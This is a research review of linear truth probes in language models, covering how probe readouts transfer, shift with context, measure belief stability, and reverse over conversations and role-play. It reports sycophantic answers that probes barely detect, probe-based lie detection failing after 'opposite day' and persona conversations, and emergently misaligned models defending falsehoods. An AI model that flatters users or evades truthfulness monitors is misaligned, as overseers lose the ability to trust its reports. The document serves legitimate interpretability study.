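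These failures are hard to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers. If an 8-billion-weight model can't count the German cities in a list without writing out its reasoning, its embedding may not contain a judgement for a probe to find. The harder statements are also longer, and the largest model in the study had about 9 billion weights.

### Asking the model to judge

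The truth directions also changed when Poulis and colleagues added a request to the prompt, putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For statements about one or two facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Different wordings of the request gave similar directions, and with several of these wordings, a probe trained on simple sums ranked all the true statements about cities above the false ones.

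The control experiments suggest that the request was not the main cause. When the prompt kept the question but left out the word "Answer", the directions stayed close to those for the bare statement. A prompt with "Answer:" but a meaningless opening ("Green table running bright") also moved the directions, though not as far, and transfer between tasks did not improve in the same way.

One possible explanation is that "Answer:" makes the model prepare its next word, so the probe partly reads the upcoming "yes" or "no". Marks and Tegmark found something similar at the end of their prompts, where late embeddings translated directly into words like "true". A bare statement ending in a full stop doesn't require such an answer. The two directions could then represent different things, the model's judgement about a sentence and the answer it is about to output.

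### Larger models and logical form

Marks and Tegmark observed that the directions for related statements became more similar as models grew. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this on negation with eight models and six topics. They trained probes on affirmative statements and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on its negations was above 0.5, a lenient standard because 0.5 is chance level.

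| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with or without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, with or without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with or without instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues concluded that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed because of the model rather than the method. The type of probe made little difference in the stronger models. They also checked that probes could not create a truth direction by themselves. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

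But they used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, close to the point where Poulis and colleagues found t_P and t_G evenly matched, so the result of four out of six probably understates what the model does a few layers later. Levinstein and Herrmann's failures are harder to explain this way, because their probes read the last layers of LLaMA 30b, and the model should have processed negation long before then. This suggests either that the older model had a weakness or that the information was lost by the time the model was about to produce its next word.

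On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also transferred to statements joined by "and" or by "or", though on three topics they did noticeably better with "and". They also transferred to multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy on the last answer was about the same whether or not some of the earlier worked examples were wrong.

### Misspelt, reordered and translated statements

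Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements while mostly keeping their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and put them in the word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character ("Much to learn, you still have"). They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens.

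Researchers trained new probes on each altered version of the statements, so a poor result means that true and false statements have become harder to tell apart in the embeddings. They found this in ten models from four families. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.96 on simple statements and fell as perplexity rose. Negation, however, did not worsen the results of probes trained on negated statements, which suggests that earlier failures came from how the probes were trained and not from a lack of information in the embeddings.

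Haller and colleagues conclude that models have shallow knowledge tied to familiar phrasing. Their results also allow a milder interpretation, that a badly misspelt name stops the model from working out what the statement is about. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether the statements were true, its answers deteriorated faster than the linear probe's (the fitted slopes were −0.64 and −0.43). If the model can no longer work out the answer, a faithful probe should fail too.

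This does not explain everything. Llama 3.1 70B had one of the steepest declines for probes, with a slope of −1.53 compared with −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B, yet larger models' own answers worsened slightly less than smaller models' answers did. Apparently, the large model could still use information that had become harder for a probe to read. Translation also did more damage than its effect on perplexity would predict.

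### General and specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for a general truth direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four.

Fiction makes this success harder to interpret. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in a story, so a probe that groups it with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is detecting something other than truth about the actual world, perhaps what is correct to say on a given subject. People also call such sentences true without believing that Frodo existed, but anyone reading the probe's output would need to know which subjects are fictional.

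The probes were barely better than chance at detecting answers that a model had changed to please a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all their data together, and it did well everywhere, including on these answers. So a general direction existed, though none of the narrower probes had learned it.

They then removed the general directions from the embeddings, along with others that several subjects shared, and trained new probes, each on a single subject. These probes were accurate on their own subject and close to chance on the others. The model thus has some general directions, some that several subjects share, and some that are specific to one subject.

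Ordinary cosine similarity between probes' directions explained only 56% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another dataset. A version that gives more weight to dimensions in which the embeddings vary a lot explained 98%. The weighted version did better because the data effectively filled fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, so a probe's weights in the rest hardly mattered.

For example, two probes with w = (1, 5) and w = (1, −5) have a cosine of −24/26, or −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if embeddings vary with a standard deviation of 10 in the first dimension and 0.1 in the second, the similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25), or 0.995, and the probes give nearly the same readouts. So the almost perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found after adding "Answer:" are, on their own, weak evidence that truth is encoded differently. Their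 finding that old probes did sharply worse at some layers after the change is better evidence.

Ying and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B along both types of direction while it answered factual questions. Steering along the specific directions raised the ratio of the probability of a right answer to that of a wrong one by about 5% on average (0.05 in the log ratio), while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07). These effects are tiny compared with those of Marks and Tegmark, who had asked a model to judge whether a statement was true. The general direction also had to cover answers meant to please a user, which may have made it less suitable for factual questions.

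Vicidomini found that a single direction performed worse than a full linear probe, especially on more varied data. On 45 pairs of familiar facts, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989. On a mixture of two more varied collections, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. Across 16 models, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the direction for "true" was not the exact opposite of the direction for "false", so a statement can score low on both.

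### Why a truth direction would form

Language models aren't trained to label statements as true or false, so any general truth direction needs explaining. Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy model that learned one from text that kept true and false statements apart, and they checked whether falsehoods also cluster in real text. Of the events in a collection of news articles that annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false, about 2.1% were false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

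The toy model reads a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. With very many possible attributes, knowing whether the first pair is correct reduces the model's average prediction error by:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The toy model still developed a truth direction when 99% of the texts were true. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches but began to separate true from false only after about 7,500.

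The model compares the capital it recalls with the one it reads. When it reads "France", it recalls "Paris" and adds a vector for it. When it reads the capital given in the text, it subtracts a vector for that capital. If the text says "Paris", the two vectors cancel, but if it says "Rome", both remain and the embedding is longer. A step that rescales embeddings to a standard length then turns this difference in length into a difference in direction, which a linear probe can detect. The rescaling also makes the model more confident about "Tokyo" after a true pair such as "France" and "Paris".

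As the theory predicts, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones, and moving its embeddings along the truth direction raised that probability again. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained their own models on one kind of fact at a time, such as where people work. They explain why a truth direction might form for each kind of fact, but not why different kinds should share one. In their setting, the "true" claim is also just the one that appears most often in the training text.

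### Many local codes, or one that appears late

The results could mean that a model has a separate code for truth for each topic or type of sentence. They could also mean that it has a single code, which appears only when the model has computed whether the statement is true. In the second case, a probe should fail in layers before that computation is complete and on problems the model can't solve.

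The negation results from Llama-3.1-8B strongly favour the second account, because permanent local codes for plain and negated statements would not give way to a shared code within a few layers. The truth signal for arithmetic also appears in late layers and transfers to facts about cities, as one would expect if different calculations produce results in the same form. In Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism, the truth signal likewise comes after recall, because the model must recall a fact before it can compare the text with it.

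The specific directions that survived in Ying and colleagues' experiment show that the model doesn't encode truth only through one shared code in the late layers. This is a limited objection to uniformity, because a model can keep local clues, such as whether a city and a country usually appear together, alongside a shared code. In Haller and colleagues' largest model, probes lost accuracy on altered wording faster than the model's own answers did, which is a stronger objection.

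The evidence supports a largely shared code for the truth of short, familiar factual statements from the middle layers onwards, at least in the more capable models. It is still unclear whether counting and longer sums use the same code. Researchers could test this by taking only problems that a model demonstrably gets right and checking, at every layer, whether a probe trained on simple facts ranks them correctly. If the probe still failed in layers after the model had reached the answer, that would be good evidence for separate codes.

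## Revising on evidence and being swayed by irrelevant text

Most of the probes discussed so far were applied to statements with no text before them. In ordinary use, a statement comes after instructions, documents and earlier remarks, all of which change its embedding. Whether such a change counts against the embedding holding a stable belief-like state depends on whether the added text is evidence about the statement, as in the example of Tom and the museum.

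A probe's readout should sometimes change with context. Suppose a model is given "Four children are playing in some water" and then "The children are wet". If the readout for the second sentence were the same as it would be without the first, either the model would have failed to use strong evidence or the probe would be measuring something other than the model's judgement. Many sentences are also neither true nor false until context establishes whom or what they are about.

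An experimenter therefore needs at least two tests, as these invented readouts show:

| How the readout behaves | No added text | Supporting text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows the evidence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It never changes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It rises after any text | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Irrelevant text alone cannot tell the first row from the second, and supporting text alone cannot tell the first from the third.

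### Supporting, negated and scrambled premises

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues ran both tests in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). They paired each hypothesis with premises that either supported or contradicted it. Some pairs described a picture that the model could not see, like the one about the wet children. Others came from school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June, with premises like "New York is located in the northern hemisphere".

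They tested each hypothesis in five contexts: the premise marked as correct, the premise marked as incorrect, an unrelated premise, random characters in place of the premise, and no premise. They applied several kinds of linear probe to the hypothesis's embeddings in two Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo-7B, another open model.

Their basic measure is the premise effect, the readout for the hypothesis after the affirmed premise minus the readout for the hypothesis alone. They used it to scale the effect of text that should have made no difference:

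error = |readout after scrambled premise − readout alone| / |premise effect|

The error is the shift in the readout caused by random characters, divided by the shift caused by a supporting premise. If a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after the premise and 0.65 after random characters, the error is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. The ideal is 0, and 1 means that the random characters moved the readout as far as the premise did. A second score uses unrelated premises instead of random characters.

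The table gives average results on science questions for two logistic regression probes of Llama-2-7B, one trained on hypotheses alone and the other on hypotheses with affirmed premises.

| Text before the hypothesis | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting premise, "correct" | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supporting premise, "incorrect" | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
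| Contradicting premise, "incorrect" | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradicting premise, "correct" | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Error for scrambled premises | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Error for unrelated premises | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Relevant premises moved the readouts a long way in the right direction, even for a probe trained without premises. But irrelevant text typically moved that probe's readout about as far. Training with premises roughly halved this problem, so part of it came from the probe rather than the model. The larger Llama model did not have consistently lower errors.

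These error scores ignore direction. The real premises pushed readouts consistently up or down, whereas irrelevant text may have raised some and lowered others, which would add noise more than bias. Random characters are also extremely unlikely text, and Haller and colleagues found that unusual wording makes true and false statements harder to separate. Unusual wording can't be the whole explanation, because the unrelated premises were in ordinary English and caused nearly as much error.

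If a prompt says it is incorrect that New York is in the northern hemisphere, a model could take the prompt at its word or rely on what it already knows. Schouten and colleagues gave each approach its own error score, and no model can score zero on both. On the science questions, the readouts came closer to taking the prompt at its word. In the later layers of OLMo, this tendency was stronger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the version without that training.

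A model has no knowledge of its own about the pictures, so it has to rely on the prompt. Yet one probe trained with premises gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.90 after a description the prompt called correct, and 0.81 after one it called incorrect. Someone who learns that "Four children are playing in some water" is a wrong description has lost the main reason to think that the children are wet. The description might be wrong only because there are three children in the water, but 0.81 is still hard to justify. The probe's output seems to reflect that the description and hypothesis go together, and to be largely unaffected by the word "incorrect".

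Schouten and colleagues also pushed the embeddings of affirmed premises towards falsity in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, without altering the text. The readouts for supported hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and those for contradicted hypotheses rose. These opposite movements suggest that the model uses a premise's position along the direction when it works out what follows, because both readouts should have moved the same way if later tokens had simply copied the push. However, the effect is partial, and the experiment measured it along the same direction rather than in the model's answers.

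### Relevant and random context

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared how relevant and irrelevant text affect newer models. They prompted a model to support each statement and then to refute it. They subtracted the embedding for the false response from the one for the true response to get what they called a truth vector. They did this with and without a relevant passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, and measured the angle between the two vectors and the change in length.

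In all four models, the vectors with and without context were almost perpendicular in early layers. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers, though never to zero, and then stayed the same or grew again, depending on the data.

They then replaced the relevant passage with random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia paragraphs, or passages belonging to other statements. In 143 of 160 combinations of model, dataset and type of random text, relevant text had a significantly larger effect on the angle, the length or both. The difference often appeared in the angle in the two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and mainly in the length in the two smaller ones. The exceptions included dense legal texts about corporate lobbying, which may have been little easier for the models to use than nonsense.

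The most informative results are for passages that agreed or disagreed with what a model already knew. In Llama's final layer, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did, and agreeing passages turned it 7 to 10 degrees less than readable random text did. We would expect a believer to change more when contradicted than when told what it already believes. But we would also expect unrelated text to change a believer even less than agreeing text does, and here the unrelated text turned the vector more.

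The angle is an indirect measure of belief. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged, so the angle alone cannot show that the vectors concern truth rather than, for example, the difference between agreeing and disagreeing. Adarsh and colleagues also found no consistent link between these geometric changes and changes in the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False". Their comparison with random text, which covers only the final layer, shows that relevance affects the embeddings, but it doesn't show how a fixed probe's readouts would change.

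### Context as accumulating evidence

If context acts as evidence, its effects should follow a rule. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed one based on Bayes' theorem. In its logarithmic form, the theorem says that the log odds of a hypothesis after some evidence equal the log odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence. They suggested that examples in the prompt supply the evidence and that steering changes the starting point:

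log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b reflects the model's initial leaning, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The sigmoid function turns the log odds into a probability.

If b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability without steering is 0.02 with no examples, 0.12 with four, 0.50 with 16 and 0.88 with 36. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, four examples are enough to reach 0.50. The probability rises slowly at first and then quickly, although the log odds never change suddenly. A model's answer can therefore change abruptly even if its updating is gradual and regular.

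They tested the rule mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts containing up to 128 answers typical of a character such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The model was then asked whether a new statement was something it would say. For steering strengths not used to fit the rule, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The rule also predicted how many examples would make the model adopt the new character.

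The sceptic's opponent could point to a rule like this as something stable. The model's answers change with the context, but b, γ and α stay fixed, like Tom's view of what the museum's sign would mean. The rule discounts later examples, whereas in the simplest Bayesian account, independent examples of equal quality each add the same amount of evidence. With α = 0.5, four times as many examples give only twice the evidence. That might be sensible if the examples are repetitive.

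The model in this experiment updates something closer to a guess about which character is speaking, so the experiment provides little evidence about beliefs such as where Paris is. Bigelow and colleagues also report that their rule fits averages better than individual responses, and that steering had no clear effect on some models. Their derivation assumes that directions for different concepts hardly interfere with each other, but *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks a model's readouts as a story unfolds, found that steering for sadness also affected the readout for anger.

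### Leitgeb's stability theory

These experiments measure how a readout responds when particular text is added. A theory of stable belief has to specify which additions should leave a belief unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines the Lockean thesis as the proposal that one should believe a proposition if and only if one's degree of belief in it exceeds a certain threshold. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* gives two well-known drawbacks of this thesis. A person can believe two things without believing that both are true, and their beliefs may contradict each other. For example, suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one will win. With a threshold of 0.95, one should believe of each ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win.

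Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, added the requirement that the probability stay high under further suppositions. The slides *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* define it formally. A proposition X is stable at threshold r if:

P(X | Y) > r for every Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero

"Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.99, but this falls to 0.5 if we suppose that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins. The proposition is therefore not stable at r = 0.5, and one no longer has to believe it. The theory thus separates high probabilities that are fragile from those that are secure.

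The theory is strict, since a single unfavourable supposition is enough to disqualify a belief. Douven and Rott recount Rott's earlier criticism that it is too sceptical because it leaves a believer with too few informative beliefs. An all-or-nothing test of a language model on thousands of statements would probably exclude almost all of them.

### Grading stability

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, which Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad published in September 2026, avoids this by treating stability as a matter of degree, as described earlier. For a believed statement P, the formula is:

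γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

The x's are all the other statements in the test that the model does not reject, including those on which it suspends judgement, and t is the threshold for belief. This γ is unrelated to the constant in Bigelow and colleagues' rule.

To apply the formula, the researchers trained a probe that gives each statement three probabilities, for true, false and neither. They counted a statement as believed if "true" was the most probable, and they set t to the lowest "true" probability among the believed statements. To estimate Pr(P | x), they gave the model the sentence "Given x, P." and used a second probe to read how true it was.

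Suppose that t is 0.45 and that the second probe gives these invented readouts:

| Added statement x | Oslo is in Norway, given x | Surat is in India, given x |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Lima is in Peru | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates (invented places) | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The belief about Surat survives all four additions, so its stability is 1, while the belief about Oslo survives three and has a stability of 0.75. The model might be equally confident in both statements when each appears alone, but it has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden.

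The study tested 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, on three subjects. The median across models of average belief stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for what medicines treat and 0.74 for the meanings of words. City locations had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models, and larger models were not consistently more stable. The strength of a model's belief in a statement alone accounted for only 39 to 47% of the variation in stability, so measuring stability gives some information that confidence does not.

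They also checked whether the readouts for P, for x and for "Given x, P." could all belong to one consistent set of probabilities. At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly consistent, but the typical adjustment needed to make them so was only 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. These are good results for systems that nobody trained to obey the laws of probability, although even a small adjustment can move a readout across the threshold.

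In the most important test, which was behavioural, the researchers paired statements that a model believed about equally strongly but with different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, challenged its answer three times as a disagreeing user might, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved at each step. The probability moved more on average for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

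If each combination were a fair coin toss, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 29,000 attempts. But the combinations aren't independent, because they share statements and model families. The effects were also small, with median differences of one to three percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 cases. Stability seems to be a weak predictor of how a model behaves under pressure.

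### Probes that define what they measure

The measure uses a probe to identify which statements the model believes, takes the lowest score among them as the threshold, and applies a probe of the same kind to the conditional statements. If these probes detect what most people believe, or what reliable sources tend to contain, the measure describes the stability of that property instead of the model's beliefs. A single borderline statement can also change the result. In the example above, if the weakest belief had scored 0.55 instead of 0.45, the stability of the Oslo belief would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.5 without any change in the model.

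The second probe's training labels cause a less obvious problem, because they depend only on whether x and P are each true, false or neither, and not on whether x is relevant to P. If x is false, the label for "Given x, P." is "neither". Otherwise it is the same as the label for P. "Oslo is in Norway" therefore gets the same label given that Oslo is in Sweden as it gets given any other falsehood. For a true P, the correct label is "true" for every x that is not false, so a perfect probe would give nearly all true beliefs a stability close to 1. The differences in stability that the study found must largely come from cases where the probe's output falls short of the correct label, which may happen because the model represents the fact weakly or because the probe itself is weak.

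Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad repeated the analysis with other methods. A different probe broadly reproduced the main findings, but one based on average embeddings reproduced them less well. A second way of estimating Pr(P | x) ranked the beliefs similarly but gave much higher values, so a figure such as 0.88 means little apart from the method that produced it. They also found that different models tend to be unusually stable or fragile on the same statements. They acknowledge that this could be due to the statements or the shared method as easily as the models.

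The conversations better address the worry about circularity, because changes in the model's answers can be measured without a probe. These results do not show that the probe detects belief, but a score that reflected only the probe's errors should not have predicted how a model responds to a user who disagrees.

### Believing in Bikini Bottom

An earlier study from the same group, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), compared internal stability with behaviour. It examined what happens to a model's true beliefs when claims that are neither true nor false start to count as true. Some of these claims were fictional, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others were about places, medicines and words that the researchers had invented, so they were unlikely to be in the model's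 training data.

In the behavioural version, they put 100 such claims in the prompt, asked 21 models about ordinary facts, and counted how many true statements the models stopped calling true. For statements about cities, the median was just over half after claims about invented places, compared with 17 to 27% after claims from fiction. None of this text was evidence about whether Surat is in India, so these are large failures to ignore irrelevant context. The failures were concentrated among ambiguous, technical or obscure statements.

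In the internal version, the corresponding losses were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. For this version, the researchers relabelled the fictional or invented claims as true and retrained the probe, but the models never read the 100 claims before the statement in question, so the embeddings of the true statements were exactly the same as before. The low losses therefore show only that true statements remain easy to separate after the labels change, not that the models' inner beliefs stayed stable while their answers changed. Testing how a readout responds to a change of context would require applying a frozen probe to true statements that follow the 100 claims in the prompt.

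### Measuring stability from answers alone

Answers are a more direct source of evidence about irrelevant context, and they raise no question about what a probe has found. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a sentence on the same topic in front of a question without giving anything away. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They compared the model's answers with and without such sentences:

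consistency = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

The distance runs from 0 to 1. Across 16 models and six sets of tasks, answers that changed less were more likely to be right. On short factual questions, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82, slightly better than the 0.79 from asking the same question repeatedly. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 0.92 and 0.86, respectively.

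*Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) proposes two internal counterparts to such scores. One measures whether an item of knowledge keeps its identity in the model's internal state, and the other measures whether the relations between items keep their structure. Both are applied across 76,766 controlled queries to 16 models.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added interfering text, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. A model can evidently give the same answer consistently and still be easily swayed from it.

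Their alternative score also uses related questions:

score = f × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m)

Here f is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and f₁ to fₘ are the corresponding rates for m neighbouring questions, such as others about the same person. A model that is always right on the main question and right 90%, 90% and 40% of the time on three neighbours scores 0.69. Among questions that the models always answered correctly, the researchers compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. Under pressure from simulated peers, four models lost 11 to 19% of their accuracy in the high group and 23 to 29% in the low group.

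This supports the idea behind graded stability, that a belief's neighbours help keep it stable, and it doesn't require a probe. But the score measures secure knowledge more than belief, because it counts correct answers and so a firm, well-connected false belief would score badly.

The interference also mixed evidence with irrelevant text. In some tests, several peers agreed on an answer, which is some evidence for it, and an uncertain person might reasonably give way. In other tests, the added text contained only true facts about someone else, such as Leibniz when the answer was Newton. Changing an answer because of those facts is an error. We could not tell how much of the change was a mistake from a single drop in accuracy measured across both kinds of text.

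Xu and colleagues then trained a model to answer questions about newly learned facts the same way whatever text came before the question. Its accuracy under interference averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best ordinary method. They warn that the same technique could make false information harder to correct. A model trained this way would do well on any test that used only irrelevant text, including Wu and colleagues', but it might be just as unlikely to change its answers when shown that they were wrong.

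## Conversations, role-play and whose belief is being read

A conversation can give a model evidence or distractions, and it can also give the model a persona, a character to play who may assert things the model would otherwise deny. When a probe's readout changes partway through a conversation, the model may have changed its judgement, or the probe may be reading the judgement of a new character.

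### A direction that reverses

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that readouts can be unstable. The researchers worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as though it had already answered. They then trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the embeddings of those answers.

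To follow the probe through a conversation, they calculated a margin score:

margin = the sum, over all questions, of φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)

Here φ is w·h + b, the probe's score before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. The table gives invented scores for the question about sound.

| Point in the conversation | φ("No"), right | φ("Yes"), wrong | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
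| Start | 4 | −3 | 7 |
| After both scores fall by 5 | −1 | −8 | 7 |
| After a reversal | −2 | 3 | −5 |

A negative margin means that wrong answers score higher than right ones overall. The middle row shows that the margin stays the same when both answers' scores change equally. In that row, a lie detector that flagged every score below zero would wrongly flag the right answer, even though the margin is the same as at the start.

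The researchers then added a short exchange in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including one in which the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun. After this exchange, the margin for new science questions became negative. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

The probe might have detected only the answer the model was supposed to give, as Jayabahu's probe did with rivals. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions, labelled according to the facts, to the training data. They then looked for a direction that worked with and without the opposite-day prompt.

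The researchers tested the new probe on two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but they replayed both as though it had. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. This happened at nearly all the layers where the probe initially separated right answers from wrong ones.

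Gemma's own answers changed too. The table gives their accuracy.

| Questions about | No earlier text (%) | Opposite day (%) | Consciousness conversation (%) | Chakras conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong, so the reversed readout agreed with its answers. This is a problem for using probes to catch a model's falsehoods. It is weaker evidence that the probe had stopped reading the model's judgement, because that judgement may have changed. The consciousness result is harder to interpret, since people disagree about the right answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

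The readout could also change back quickly. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readout swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. When the researchers ended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin partly recovered but did not become positive. Lampinen and colleagues take such rapid swings as a sign that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

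Stories changed the readouts much less than the conversations did. After the model appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, readouts for questions on that topic hardly moved. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model with Gemma's name that becomes conscious. False statements in the context were therefore not enough to reverse the readout. It seems to matter whether the model appears to have asserted them as its own view, although two stories are a small sample.

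The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of earlier text. These results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models grow.

Steering was unreliable as well. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token just before the answer, that made Gemma more likely to say "Yes". Pushing the embedding in that direction still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation. This direction came from a different position than the factuality direction, so the experiment does not show whether Gemma uses the factuality direction to choose its answers.

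### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black found much smaller changes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because both kinds are false, a difference in how their readouts change points to the character's views rather than the statements' truth.

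They created the characters in four ways. The first was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The second was a list of up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. The third was ordinary further training on 300 answers written in character. The fourth was character training, a more thorough method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trains on descriptions of itself in that role.

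For comparison, they studied models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. These models were trained on bad medical advice, and the Llama model then gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions.

A truth probe read the embedding of each statement's last token. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled its scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. The lift is how far a statement's score rose:

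lift = rescaled score after the change − rescaled score before it

| Type of training | False statements tested | Lift, Llama 3.3 70B | Lift, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | Accepted by the character | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Character training | Accepted by the character | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Bad medical advice | Denying historical atrocities or praising their perpetrators | +0.28 | +0.15 |

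Ordinary training moved Llama's readout only a twentieth of the way from false to true, although the model identified itself as the character in 98% of its answers. After training, falsehoods the character would have accepted scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for truths it would have accepted. System prompts and lists of biographical facts also had little effect on which statements the probe classified as true.

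The researchers tested whether the models would stand by a claim by having them assert it and then replying that many experts disagree. After ordinary training in character, Llama stood by the character's false beliefs 14% of the time. After character training, it did so 62% of the time and also denied modern truths much more often. The misaligned model defended 56% of its false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play mainly changes a model's output, while deeper training can begin to change what it represents as true.

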